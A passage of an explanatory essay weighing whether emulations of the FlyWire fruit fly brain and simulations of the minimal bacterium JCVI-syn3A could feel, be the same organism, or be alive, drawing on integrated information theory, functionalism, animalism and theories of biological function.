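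Marshall and colleagues also replaced the network with another four-unit network that follows different rules. The new network's causal structure was very different, but the computer simulating it had much the same simple structure as before. If the theory is right, a computer would therefore have nearly the same experience whether it was simulating a fly in pain or doing someone's accounts. That experience would consist of many tiny fragments unrelated to flies or accounts.

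The result for 117 units comes from a calculation, but extending it to a computer that could simulate a fly relies on an argument. Marshall and colleagues reason that larger computers of the same design also force signals through bottlenecks, and that grouping their parts into larger units doesn't help. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. Tononi and Christof Koch had already claimed something similar about a flawless simulation of a human brain, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) disputes their claim.

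How much this matters depends on whether the theory is true. The best evidence for it comes from a method that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the response is. The measure reliably distinguishes conscious people from those under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep. Marshall and colleagues say their theory predicted this, but they acknowledge that proponents of many rival theories now claim to explain it too. We can also learn little about computers from these experiments, because everyone in them had a human brain.

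The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, under the theory, a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than any human if it were large enough. In his reply, Tononi accepted that even a plain grid of simple units could be conscious. Aaronson's objection gives people little reason to doubt the theory's conclusion about computers unless they find a conscious grid absurd.

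### What Kanai and Ma want a program to match

Kanai and Ma defend a kind of functionalism on which some exact simulations would be conscious and others would not. They distinguish four relations between a system and its target.

| Relation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Simulation | An observer interprets the system's states as standing for the target's |
| Implementation | The system's states change as the computation requires, for every relevant input |
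| Realisation | Implementation, and the states are real divisions within the system that affect what it does |
| Duplication | The same organisation and the same relevant physical constitution |

On their view, consciousness requires realisation, which is more than simulation but less than duplication. The difference between implementation and realisation matters because a clever observer could invent a code that makes a complicated object appear to carry out almost any computation. If the coded states stop behaving as the computation requires when someone disturbs the object, they were only a product of the code.

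Matching inputs and outputs isn't enough for realisation, as a lookup table shows. Kanai and Ma illustrate what else has to match with a system that has two internal variables, x and y, and an input u. All three are 0 or 1, and the output is x. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1:

x(t + 1) = y(t)

y(t + 1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

Suppose both variables start at 0 and the system receives a single input of 1. The pulse alternates between x and y, so the output is 1 on every second step. If an experimenter sets y to 0 at step 1, the pulse is lost and the output stays at 0.

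| Step | Input u | x | y | x if the experimenter sets y to 0 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A machine with separate registers for x and y would respond in the same way if an experimenter changed the register for y. A lookup table has nothing that corresponds to y, so the experimenter would have nothing to change. A program realises a fly's brain only if every such intervention on the brain has a counterpart in the program, with corresponding effects on both the program's internal states and its output.

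Kanai and Ma then prove that if a conscious property depends only on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same property. The proof is very short, and they say that it follows almost directly from their definitions. They don't try to show that consciousness does depend only on organisation, so the theorem can't refute Seth or Tononi. It does show that calling something a simulation is not by itself an argument against its being conscious, so a critic has to specify what the simulation lacks.

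Real copies are never perfect, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. If two systems' organisations differ by less than ε, and a change in organisation never changes experience by more than L times as much, then their experiences differ by less than Lε. A small error in a fly's emulation would then make only a small difference to what it feels, provided L is not too large. But L might be very large, and nobody knows how to measure the difference between two experiences of a fly.

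It is also unclear whether an ordinary computer realises the brain it simulates. Kanai and Ma leave this open. One reason to think it does is that the program passes a test much like the one above. If someone changes the number that stores a simulated neuron's voltage, the other simulated neurons respond as the fly's neurons would. However, *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* points out that the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than those for two unconnected ones. The connection exists only in what the processor does with the numbers.

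Tononi's supporters would add that the hardware determines what the real units are. Kanai and Ma reply that the choice of units comes from outside the system, and that a unit could instead be a combination of many physical parts. They also question the theory's assumption that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that assumption, a computer might have the causal structure of its hardware at one scale and that of a fly's brain at another. But they admit they have no rule for choosing the scale that matters for consciousness, so they can't yet use their account to determine whether a particular computer is conscious.

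### Hardware built like a brain

Neuromorphic hardware has physical parts that work somewhat like neurons and synapses. It could share much of a brain's causal structure without being alive, which makes it useful for distinguishing the three views.

*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* uses a forest fire on a chessboard to explain how neuromorphic hardware differs from an ordinary computer. Students could stand candles on the squares and follow the rules of the forest-fire model, lighting each candle next to a burning one. The flames would be real, but the students would be spreading the fire. If they used closely spaced matches instead, the matches would light one another, and the result would duplicate a forest fire. The processor in an ordinary computer works like the students, whereas the artificial neurons in neuromorphic hardware can affect one another through physical connections,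 like the matches.

Some hardware can also match the brain's physical quantities more closely than an ordinary computer does. Ordinary computers often store a number as a pattern of charge in 32 tiny capacitors. In the usual format, the number 1 takes seven charged capacitors and the number 2 takes only one, so the stored charge can fall when a simulated voltage doubles. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. If a memristor acts as a synapse, a change in the synapse's strength can be a proportional change in the memristor's resistance.

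Brinz therefore argues that analogue chips with memristors could duplicate the computations described by simple models of neural networks. A machine of wooden levers, strings and pulleys, which researchers have built, could do the same. Duplicating the brain would take more, including synapses that respond to dopamine and parts that work by moving ions. Separate devices already have most of the necessary features, but connecting millions of them in the right way would be harder.

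Some chips called "neuromorphic" are digital, and these arguments hardly apply to them. One is Loihi 2, on which researchers have run worm models. SpiNNaker2, a system designed for up to 10 million artificial neurons, about as many as a zebrafish has, is also digital. These machines divide the work among many small processors, but each processor still updates numbers stored in memory.

Under Tononi's theory, a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its causal structure were very similar to ours, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021). No one knows whether any real design would qualify. In 2025, Marshall and colleagues planned to analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer while it simulates another system. A neuromorphic computer is harder to analyse than an ordinary one, whose bottlenecks allow shortcuts in the calculation.

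They expected the machine to have little causal structure of its own, a rich structure that matches the target's, or a rich structure that doesn't. The last result would be the strangest, because the theory would then imply that a machine simulating a fly has a rich experience unlike anything the fly feels.

### One fly on three machines

Suppose flies feel something, and engineers run the same perfect emulation of a fly's brain on an ordinary computer and on analogue neuromorphic hardware. They also put a copy of the ordinary computer into a robot that has to find its own power and repair its own damage. The table gives the likely conclusion under each view.

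| View | Ordinary computer | Neuromorphic hardware | Robot with an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth's biological naturalism | Feels nothing | Feels nothing, unless it is also alive | Closer to feeling, but probably still nothing |
| Integrated information theory | Nothing like the fly's experience | The fly's experience, if the causal structure matches | Nothing like the fly's experience |
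| Kanai and Ma's functionalism | The fly's experience, if the computer realises the brain's organisation | The fly's experience, with less doubt about realisation | Same as for the ordinary computer |

Seth is less certain than his row of the table suggests. He also describes possibilities in which consciousness depends on continuous processes, precise timing or electric fields but not on life itself. In those cases, neuromorphic hardware with those features might be conscious. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

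The choice of hardware should therefore matter even to someone who can't decide between the views. If they consider the three views equally likely and ignore all others, they should give the emulation on an ordinary computer at most a one in three chance of feeling what the fly feels, because this is possible only under functionalism. On neuromorphic hardware, the limit rises to two in three. The emulated fly could behave identically on both machines, so watching it would not reveal the difference.

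Putting the computer into a robot makes no difference on Tononi's view, because the computer still has the same causal structure. The body might matter to functionalists if a fly's experience depends on the constant exchange between its brain and body. But Kanai and Ma would accept a virtual body in a virtual world if it had the right organisation, so on their view a robot body has no advantage over a virtual one.

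For biological naturalists, the robot's needs are real in a way that a virtual fly's hunger is not, because the robot stops if it fails to find power. Seth accepts that such a robot could regulate itself as living things do, but says it would still lack autopoiesis, because it doesn't produce the material it is made of. A robot that built its own motors, batteries and chips from raw materials would come much closer to autopoiesis. Biologists have now simulated a cell, which raises the separate question of whether a simulated cell could count as alive because it rebuilds itself inside a program.

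## The fly that was sliced for the map and the copies made from it

People who agree that the right emulation on the right hardware would feel whatever a fly feels could still disagree about whether it is the fly that researchers copied. The FlyWire map, used in both Shiu's brain model and Eon's virtual fly, came from a single fly's brain.

The fly was a seven-day-old adult female when researchers at the Janelia campus killed her. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, describe her as a cross between two laboratory strains: w1118, which has a mutation for white eyes, and Canton-S, a standard wild type. Both strains were inbred, so her sisters would have had nearly the same genes. She had lived in a vial with males and was sexually mature, so she may have left offspring. Nobody seems to have recorded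 how she behaved.

The team dissected several such flies in cold saline and prepared their brains for the electron microscope. They then X-rayed the brains and picked hers. Over about three weeks, they cut it into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. They lost four slices during cutting, six when the films supporting them burst, and two when the electron beam destroyed them. Photographing the rest took about 16 months.

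The map leaves out much more than the twelve missing slices. The dissection separated the brain from the body and nerve cord, severing more than 3,600 neurons that run through the neck. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* that software found about 130 million synapses in the images. But they could attach only 44.7 percent of the receiving ends to a traced neuron, because most of the others lie on thin twigs that the software had failed to connect to their cells. They think the map still includes nearly all connections made of ten or more synapses.

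The images also have left and right swapped. In almost every fly, a structure called the asymmetric body is about four times larger on the right side of the brain, but in the map it was larger on the left. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* compared the slices under a light microscope with the electron micrographs and confirmed that the swap happened during imaging. The researchers left the raw data uncorrected because so much work already depended on the images. If modellers connected the brain to a virtual body without correcting for the swap, they would build a mirror image of the fly, and a habit of turning right would become a habit of turning left.

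If a copy of the fly preferred to turn a different way than she did, nobody would notice, because there is no record of her preference. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports this preference for another female, measured before she was dissected. In two hours in a Y-shaped maze, she turned right in 70 percent of 582 choices. An emulation of that fly should turn right about as often.

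### One fly and two programs

Suppose, contrary to fact, that the researchers had recorded everything about the FlyWire fly's brain, and that a laboratory now runs a perfect emulation of it in a virtual body. Someone else downloads the same file and starts a second copy. Call the fly F and the programs A and B. If A is F, then B must be F too, because both came from the same scan in the same way. But they can't both be F, because A and B would then be one and the same, and A may be feeding while B is asleep.

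Eric Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this is a problem even if nobody starts the second copy. The process that produced A would have been the same either way, so if it doesn't turn the fly into A when there are two copies, it is hard to see how it could when there is one.

The usual reply comes from philosophers who think that people persist through psychological continuity. On this view, a later person is you if their mental states resemble and are caused by yours in the way that your states today resemble and are caused by yesterday's. To deal with copies, these philosophers add a rule that there must be no branching. The fly would then live on as A until someone started B, and then cease to exist even though nothing had changed in A's computer. Olson calls this rule arbitrary. He also points out that it would make a harmless scan fatal. A fly walking unhurt around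 her vial would cease to exist if someone started a copy of her elsewhere.

Defenders could reply that in this case she is still the fly in the vial because she still has her body. But they would then have to explain why having the same body matters only when the body survives the scan.

Olson adds a puzzle about the difference between an original and a replica, in which two societies have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself a traumatic interrogation, while the Austrian society wants to bring him back to life. Both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. The same would be true of two fly laboratories if one wanted to make a replica of a fly and the other wanted to bring that fly back to life.

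Derek Parfit drew a different conclusion from branching in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant the halves into the bodies of his two brothers, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and he thought a second success could hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Yet he can't be both patients. Parfit concluded that psychological connection and continuity are what matter in survival, rather than identity, and he could have them with two people at once.

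Parfit asked what a person has reason to care about in their own future. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, similarly asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it doesn't move us into a computer. The fly presumably had no plans and no wish to be alive next week, so it is unclear what interest of hers a copy could serve. For deciding how to treat A, whether it can suffer therefore matters more than whether it is numerically the same fly, though the question of identity is still a reasonable one to ask about what A is.

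### What a fly could carry over

Psychological theories of identity are easiest to apply to beings with a rich memory. Even then, direct memory is not enough to account for identity. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, a general remembers being a young officer, and the officer remembered being a boy, but the general has forgotten being a boy. Most theorists therefore base identity on a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits.

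Flies can learn, and some of their memories last for days. A perfect emulation would have to include these memories, but the FlyWire map probably doesn't. More than half of the detected synapses are missing from the map, and *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* warns that missing synapses could erase or distort memories.

But this fly had spent her short adult life in a vial and may have remembered very little. If psychological continuity requires memories, a fly that forgot everything overnight would be a different fly in the morning, which is hard to believe. If it requires only that later states depend on earlier ones, including hunger, habits and inborn reactions, the emulation can meet the requirement. But her nearly identical sisters would have shared most of those traits, so hardly anything in the emulation's psychology would mark it as hers.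 It would be connected to her rather than to a sister mainly because her brain was the one scanned.

Philosophers disagree about whether that connection is the right kind. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide psychological view, on which any causal route from earlier mental states to later ones will do, from a narrow view, on which the route must run through a continuing brain. He considers the narrow view the closest thing to a standard theory of personal identity. On that view the emulation is not the same fly, because her brain was cut into thousands of slices and the program runs on a computer.

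The fly's past also counts against relying on psychology. About two weeks before she died, she was a maggot. Metamorphosis rebuilt much of her brain, and the adult had different senses, movements and habits. Biologists still regard the maggot and the adult as one animal because the same living body developed from one into the other.

### Animalism

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies are symptoms of a deeper problem. In his view, we are material things, and a material thing can replace all its parts over time but not all at once, so it can't be sent as information. Nobody can send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, even if someone at the other end could build an exact duplicate from the message.

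Olson is a leading defender of animalism, the view that each of us is a human animal. An animal persists only while its life processes, such as metabolism, continue. Scanning its brain may destroy the animal or leave it unharmed, but doesn't turn it into data. Olson remarks that nobody could point to a computer and say it was once a microscopic embryo. The same applies to A, which was never an egg or a maggot.

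Many people resist animalism about humans because they think they would go wherever their functioning brain went. The view is much easier to accept for a fly, since hardly anyone doubts that a fly is an animal. To avoid Olson's conclusion, someone would have to assume that the vial contained both an insect and an individual mind that could leave it, which seems implausible.

Headless flies can stay alive for some time, and Weber notes that on the standard biological view an organism can survive without its brain. Animalism therefore implies that if the fly's body went on living after the team removed her brain, she was still the body, and the brain in the saline was a part she had lost. Anyone who thinks an animal goes where its brain goes would say that she went with the brain and lost the rest of her body, but on both views she is something other than the program.

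If a mind is a pattern, the sliced fly could still exist in the computer. Two computers running the same pattern would then contain one fly, just as two printed copies of a book contain the same novel. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, as patterns are. Olson replies that patterns don't change, whereas thinking beings do. Someone can move chairs from a circle into a square, but the circular arrangement itself never becomes square. A fly changes when she falls asleep and wakes up, so she can at most be an instance of a pattern, and A and B are two instances.

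In *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, Warby (2021) identifies a person with processes that a body carries out. This avoids Olson's objection, because processes can change. But A's and B's computers carry out two processes, which soon differ, so the original problem returns.

### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Chalmers's surgeon replaced neurons one by one and never left the patient without a working brain. Many people think a person could survive this but not a scan that destroys the brain. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that we should judge the two methods alike. To make the comparison fair, they assume that both methods produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

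Their argument uses an intermediate case in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones at the same instant. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance, since each artificial neuron sits right beside the one it replaces, while a copy may be across the room. Wiley and Koene reply that some distance is always involved, and that any limit on it would be arbitrary. For a human brain, they say, the tiny shifts add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. For the FlyWire fly's 139,255 neurons, shifts of 50 thousandths of a millimetre would add up to about 7 metres. Adding up the shifts is a strange way to measure distance, since no neuron's job moves more than the width of a hair, but they are right that distance alone seems a poor reason for an animal to stop existing.

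Wiley and Koene then compare instant with gradual replacement. At one neuron per second, replacing the fly's brain would take just under 39 hours. A surgeon could work twice as fast, or a thousand times as fast, and still produce the same brain. Wiley and Koene see no rate above which the patient would suddenly stop surviving, and they find it no more plausible that survival fades gradually as the rate rises. They conclude that an animal survives either all three procedures or none of them, and they favour the view that it survives all three.

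Weber replies that we already treat the speed of replacement as important for ordinary objects. A car can get new parts over many years and remain the same car, but if a garage replaced every part at once, the owner would have a new car. He explains the difference by what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. New parts take time to become part of the object that does the causing.

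He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 parts are old and 3 are new after ten units. At five parts per unit, 85 are old, and at ten parts per unit, 70 are. If all 100 are replaced at once, none are old, so none of the earlier object's parts help produce what comes next, which is also true of a scan.

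Weber has to accept either an exact level of immanent causation below which an object ceases to exist or a range of unclear cases. Wiley and Koene find both options unattractive, but anyone who holds the usual beliefs about cars and trees already has to accept one of them. A fly is at least an ordinary material object, so Weber's reply seems the better one in the fly's case.

It applies clearly to the FlyWire fly. Any program is separated from her brain by the slices, the micrographs, and an estimated 33 years of human labour correcting the traced neurons. Animalists might be more willing than Weber to say that she survives instant replacement if it affected only her brain and left the rest of her body alive, since she would then be a living fly with an artificial brain. Whichever view is right, replacement inside a living fly is a better candidate for survival than any program made from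 the slices.

Wiley and Koene also answer the problem of A and B, suggesting that an identity can split into several descendants with equal claims to the original. But a descendant is normally a different individual from its ancestor, which raises the question of whether A is the fly's offspring.

### Copying and reproduction

Many biologists and philosophers regard species as lineages, so an animal belongs to one because of its ancestors. On this view, if insects exactly like fruit flies evolved on another planet, they would not be *Drosophila melanogaster*. A program would not belong to the FlyWire fly's species just because it resembled her. It would have to descend from her, and so far flies of that species have had descendants only by reproducing.

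The philosopher of biology James Griesemer says that reproduction requires offspring that contain material that was once part of the parent and that can develop until they can reproduce in turn. A fly's egg meets both conditions, since it begins as a cell in its mother's body and grows into a fly. The emulation meets neither, because the sliced fly's material stayed on the slices and the program starts as a seven-day-old adult that can't lay eggs.

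Requiring shared material helps explain why a photograph of a fly isn't her offspring. But it seems to exclude some things that biologists say reproduce, such as retroviruses. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. An infected cell copies these into DNA and then makes new RNA from the DNA, so the new virus's genes need not contain any material from the old one's. Partly because of such cases, Godfrey-Smith drops the requirement in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He also allows reproduction that depends on outside machinery, as a virus depends on a cell. Someone could therefore say that the emulation is the fly's offspring, produced with the help of microscopes and proofreaders.

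The comparison with the virus is incomplete, however, because the virus's genes end up as RNA again and can repeat the cycle, whereas scanning turns nerve tissue into a program that can't produce a fly. Copying the file makes more programs without another scan. The emulation also has the scanned fly's wiring and no genes, while a daughter inherits genes and grows her own wiring.

On the looser account, then, the emulation could be a descendant of the fly without being a fruit fly. It would start a new line that branched off from her species. Descent also isn't enough to make something a whole animal. The cells that laboratories have grown from fruit fly embryos since the early 1970s are physically descended from flies, but nobody would call a dish of them a fly.

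### An accidental fly

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes home and greets Davidson's friends, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them through contact with the world.

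A swamp fly, formed in the same way, would be an atom-for-atom duplicate of the FlyWire fly. It would be alive and could mate with ordinary males, but it would have no ancestors.

Ruth Millikan's theory explains why ancestors might matter to what a fly's states are about. She holds that a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that helps explain why the part exists now. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and have offspring with hearts. Similarly, a signal in the fly's taste neurons is about sugar because the feeding it triggered helped her ancestors when sugar was present.

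This also explains how the signal can be wrong. If researchers activate a fly's sugar neurons with light, she extends her proboscis even though there is no food. Her state is wrong because it is about food. The swamp fly would do the same under the same light, but on Millikan's theory its state has no function and isn't about anything, so it can't be wrong.

An emulation is in a better position than the swamp fly. Millikan holds that one thing can copy another without sharing any of its matter, as long as differences in the original would have led to matching differences in the copy. If the fly had lacked a certain synapse, a perfect emulation of her would have lacked it too. The swamp fly does not depend on her in this way.

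| | Daughter from her egg | Swamp fly | Perfect emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains matter that was once part of her | Yes | No | No |
| Depends on what she was like | Partly, through her genes | No | Yes, for the brain |
| Could breed with living flies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has states about food, on Millikan's theory | Yes | No | Probably |

The fly's wiring was there to copy only because similar wiring had helped her ancestors feed, and that history seems to be enough to give the copied signal its function. The last answer is still only "probably" because the researchers copied the wiring to get a map, not because it helped flies feed, and one could argue that this breaks the history.

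Some philosophers reject historical functions and say that a part's function is what it does now for the system it belongs to. They can say that the swamp fly's signal is about sugar, because the signal helps keep the fly alive. It is harder for them to say this about the emulation, because sugar can't nourish it. Their view may therefore favour the swamp fly over the emulation, which is the reverse of what a historical theory implies.

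If the emulation inherits the fly's functions, many of its states will be false. The sugar signal is about real sugar, and a virtual world contains none. When the emulation extends its virtual proboscis towards a virtual banana, it makes the same kind of mistake as the fly under the researchers' light. Similarly, if a perfect emulation played Wormuth's version of Doom, the dopamine neurons that the program stimulates as punishment would signal harm to a body that doesn't exist, whether or not the signal felt like anything.

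On Millikan's theory, virtual sugar isn't food for A or B, though it may seem more natural to say that it is. It would be food only if programs that responded to it had left more copies than programs that didn't. A and B have no such history, because people copied the file without regard to how well either of them fed.

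## A minimal cell that was simulated while it went on evolving

A bacterium has no neurons, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. So if a simulated bacterium isn't the same organism as a living one, the reason can't be that the simulation lacks a mind.

Biologists now have a bacterium simple enough to simulate almost completely. A team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a synthetic genome with 901 genes, closely based on the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a parasite of goats. The team then tried to remove every gene the cell could do without. According to *Trimming the genomic fat*, a review of such work, the first minimal design didn't produce a living cell, so the team broke genes at random to find out which ones mattered. Some were quasi-essential, meaning that a cell without them survives but grows badly.

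An early minimal strain took about three hours to double, compared with one hour for the 901-gene strain. Putting 19 genes back produced sturdier strains with 493 genes, including JCVI-syn3A, which doubles in about 105 minutes, and its close relative syn3B. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports 30 genes that syn3A needs to survive but whose functions are unclear.

### Simulating a whole cell

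In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues simulated syn3A with more than 7,000 reactions. Their program tracks 148 kinds of small molecule, the proteins, the 503 ribosomes that build them, and the messenger RNA (working copies of genes) that the ribosomes read.

The program calculates metabolism with differential equations, which treat amounts as continuous. The cell has only about 200 messenger RNA molecules for 452 kinds of protein, too few to treat this way, so the program makes each step of reading and copying genes happen at a random moment, with a realistic average rate. As a result, two simulated cells that start out alike soon differ. One version of the model ignores where molecules are and simulates a whole cell cycle. A more detailed version includes the positions of large molecules but covers only the first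 20 minutes.

The numbers in the model come from many sources. The cell's outline and the positions of its ribosomes come from electron microscope images of a single small cell, while the protein counts come from measurements on cultures of syn3A. For most reaction rates, the team used published measurements on related organisms. They estimated the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly from *E. coli*, a gut bacterium with a genome about ten times as large as syn3A's. They also raised some measured values that looked too low, such as the count of one sugar-splitting enzyme, which they raised from 227 to 775.

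Much of the cell's behaviour still comes out of the reactions without anyone specifying it. For example, before the cell can copy its chromosome, molecules of a protein called DnaA have to form a chain on the DNA. The chain grows at the rate

k_on × N/V − k_off

where N is the number of DnaA molecules, V is the cell's volume, and the constants describe how readily the molecules attach and detach. If N doubles before V does, DnaA becomes more concentrated, and the cell may start copying its chromosome again before it has divided. This happened in 141 of the 174 simulated cells that completed a cycle.

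Another 33 simulated cells starved. Syn3A makes two molecules of a compound called PEP from each glucose molecule and must use one to import the next. Other reactions compete for the rest. If they use 1.1 of every two molecules, only 0.9 is left, so the cell takes in 10 percent less glucose and then makes less PEP, and the shortage gets worse. The starving cells recovered when the team restored glucokinase, an enzyme that processes glucose without PEP. The cell's designers had removed the gene for it. Nobody had yet tried restoring it in living cells, so experiments could prove the model wrong.

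| | Simulated syn3A | Living cells |
|---|---|---|
| Time to double | 97 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Average half-life of messenger RNA | 1.97 minutes | About 2 minutes, in a related species |
| Share of ribosomes at work | About 45% | 20 to 50%, in slow-growing *E. coli* |
| Copies of the chromosome's starting point per copy of its end point | At most 2 | More than 3 |

The model failed on the last row because the modellers didn't let a new round of copying start until the first had finished. Some of its successes are also less impressive than they look. Most simulated proteins roughly doubled in number over a cycle, as they should, but the team had used the measured protein counts to set how active each gene was. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* raises a similar problem with two other models of such cells. The makers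 of those models placed the ribosomes first and fitted the chromosome into the remaining space, so the chromosome was bound to spread through the whole cell.

The 2022 model had no machinery for division and very little gene regulation. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulate the complete cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth and division into two daughters, and match the chromosome ratio that the earlier model got wrong. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that simulating each 105-minute cycle takes six days of computing, and that the simulated cycles were on average within two minutes of the real one. The team used experiments both to adjust the simulation and to test it, so not all of these matches are predictions. Still, at the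 level of molecules and reactions, the model seems closer to an emulation of a whole organism than any existing model of a worm or fly.

### Two thousand generations in a test tube

While one group was simulating syn3A, Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues let syn3B evolve (*Evolution of a minimal cell*, 2023). They kept four populations of syn3B and four of the 901-gene strain in test tubes, and moved 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium every day for 300 days. The cells had to multiply about 101-fold each day to regain their numbers, which takes log₂(101) = 6.66 doublings, so the experiment lasted about 1,997 generations.

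Both strains had the highest mutation rate recorded in a cellular organism, about 3 mutations per 100 million DNA letters per generation. The minimal cell's genome has roughly 543,000 letters, so about one new cell in 57 carries a new mutation. No population fell below 20 million cells, so each had plenty of mutations for natural selection to act on.

To measure fitness, the team grew each strain for a day in the same tube as a fluorescent version of the 901-gene strain and compared their growth:

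W = ln(N_end / N_start) / ln(R_end / R_start)

Here N is the number of cells of the strain being tested and R is the number of fluorescent cells. If the fluorescent cells multiply 16-fold and the tested strain 4-fold, the fluorescent cells have doubled four times and the tested strain twice, so W is 0.5. The team then rescaled the results so that the original 901-gene strain scored 1.

Removing genes had reduced the minimal cell's fitness by 53 percent, to about 0.47 relative to the original 901-gene strain. After 2,000 generations, the minimal populations averaged 0.998, although the original strain's descendants had also improved by then.

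The maximum growth rate recovered less. It started 57 percent below that of the 901-gene strain and rose by at most 68 percent, which would bring it from 43 to about 72 percent of that strain's rate. The two results are compatible because success in a day-long competition depends on more than the maximum growth rate.

In the minimal populations, 14 genes had more mutations than chance would explain. Three of them, *fakA*, *clsA* and *lgt*, help build the cell membrane. Another, *ftsZ*, helps determine where a cell divides, and several populations had mutations that shortened its protein. Moger-Reischer and colleagues put one such mutation into unevolved cells of both strains. It raised fitness by 14 percent in the minimal cell and by 25 percent in the 901-gene strain, but it made the minimal cells smaller and the 901-gene cells larger.

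### Is the model now wrong?

The evolution experiment doesn't make the model wrong about syn3A. Biologists can keep bacteria frozen for years, so they can thaw some syn3A and check the model against it. The model describes something very close to the ancestor of the evolved populations.

The 2022 model shouldn't be used to predict how the evolved cells behave, and copying their DNA sequences into the program wouldn't be enough to update it. In a living cell, a mutation in *fakA* can change the shape of an enzyme and so how fast it works, but the program stores that rate as a separate number, so someone has to measure the new rate and enter it. The model has no corresponding number for *ftsZ*. The simulated cell makes the protein, but the protein has no effect on division, so shortening it would only save some energy.

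Modellers would also have to decide which of the four evolved populations to match, since each has its own mutations. Judged by likeness, a simulation left unchanged is closer to the founding cells than their evolved descendants are. But if a strain is a lineage, the descendants belong to it and the simulation doesn't.

### Would a complete simulation be alive?

Thornburg and colleagues presumably meant the phrase "to life on a computer" in their 2026 title figuratively. Supporters of strong artificial life would mean it literally, because they think life is a pattern of organisation that a computer could have, just as a cell does.

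Christopher Langton, the computer scientist who founded the field of artificial life, was impressed that logicians had learned to describe a machine without mentioning what it is made of. In *Artificial Life*, he wants biology to do something similar and study life as it could be, not just life on Earth. He warns against calling life a computation merely because computers are the tool for studying it. But *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson, 1997) quotes his argument that any definition broad enough to cover all known organisms will also cover some computer processes. The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that compete for computer time and memory, and described its inhabitants as made entirely of machine instructions.

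Whether Langton is right depends on how we define life. If living means growing, reproducing and evolving, some programs may qualify. If it means taking in matter and energy and building one's own parts from them, simulated syn3A does not. The simulation calculates an uptake of 15,000 glucose molecules per second, but the computer uses no glucose. When 33 of the simulated cells starved, the computer kept running and recorded their decline.

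The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee argued in 1989 that a simulation of life, however good, is not a realisation of it. He did not rule out artificial organisms, and he thought one sign of them would be an ability to measure their surroundings. Thompson (2012) lists some of Pattee's questions, including whether anything alive must have symbolic genes and a material body. In *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee (2001) holds that evolution, at least, requires genetic symbols to be distinct from the physical construction they control. A gene carries the same instruction however quickly the cell reads it, whereas building a protein takes time and energy.

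In living syn3A, genes control the construction of the ribosomes that read them. The simulation represents both as numbers in memory, and neither builds the computer that processes those numbers. The simulated cell therefore lacks the self-production that Seth considers necessary for consciousness.

Langton once put his case to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad by asking him to imagine a simulation of the whole biosphere, starting around the origin of life and continuing until simulated versions of the two men had the same conversation. Harnad accepted that every property of real life could have a counterpart in this simulation. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994), he replies that having a counterpart of a property is different from having the property. He thinks a virtual organism is a set of symbols that people can interpret as alive, much as they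 interpret the words in a book, whereas a real organism is alive whether or not anyone interprets it.

The comparison with a book is only partly fair, because words on a page don't affect one another, but the numbers in the syn3A program do, like those in a simulated brain. Human interpretation is needed only for the program's numbers to represent enzymes and sugar. Langton's supporters therefore have to claim that the right relationships between states are enough for life, while Harnad has to claim that life also needs the chemistry, or something physical that plays the same role.

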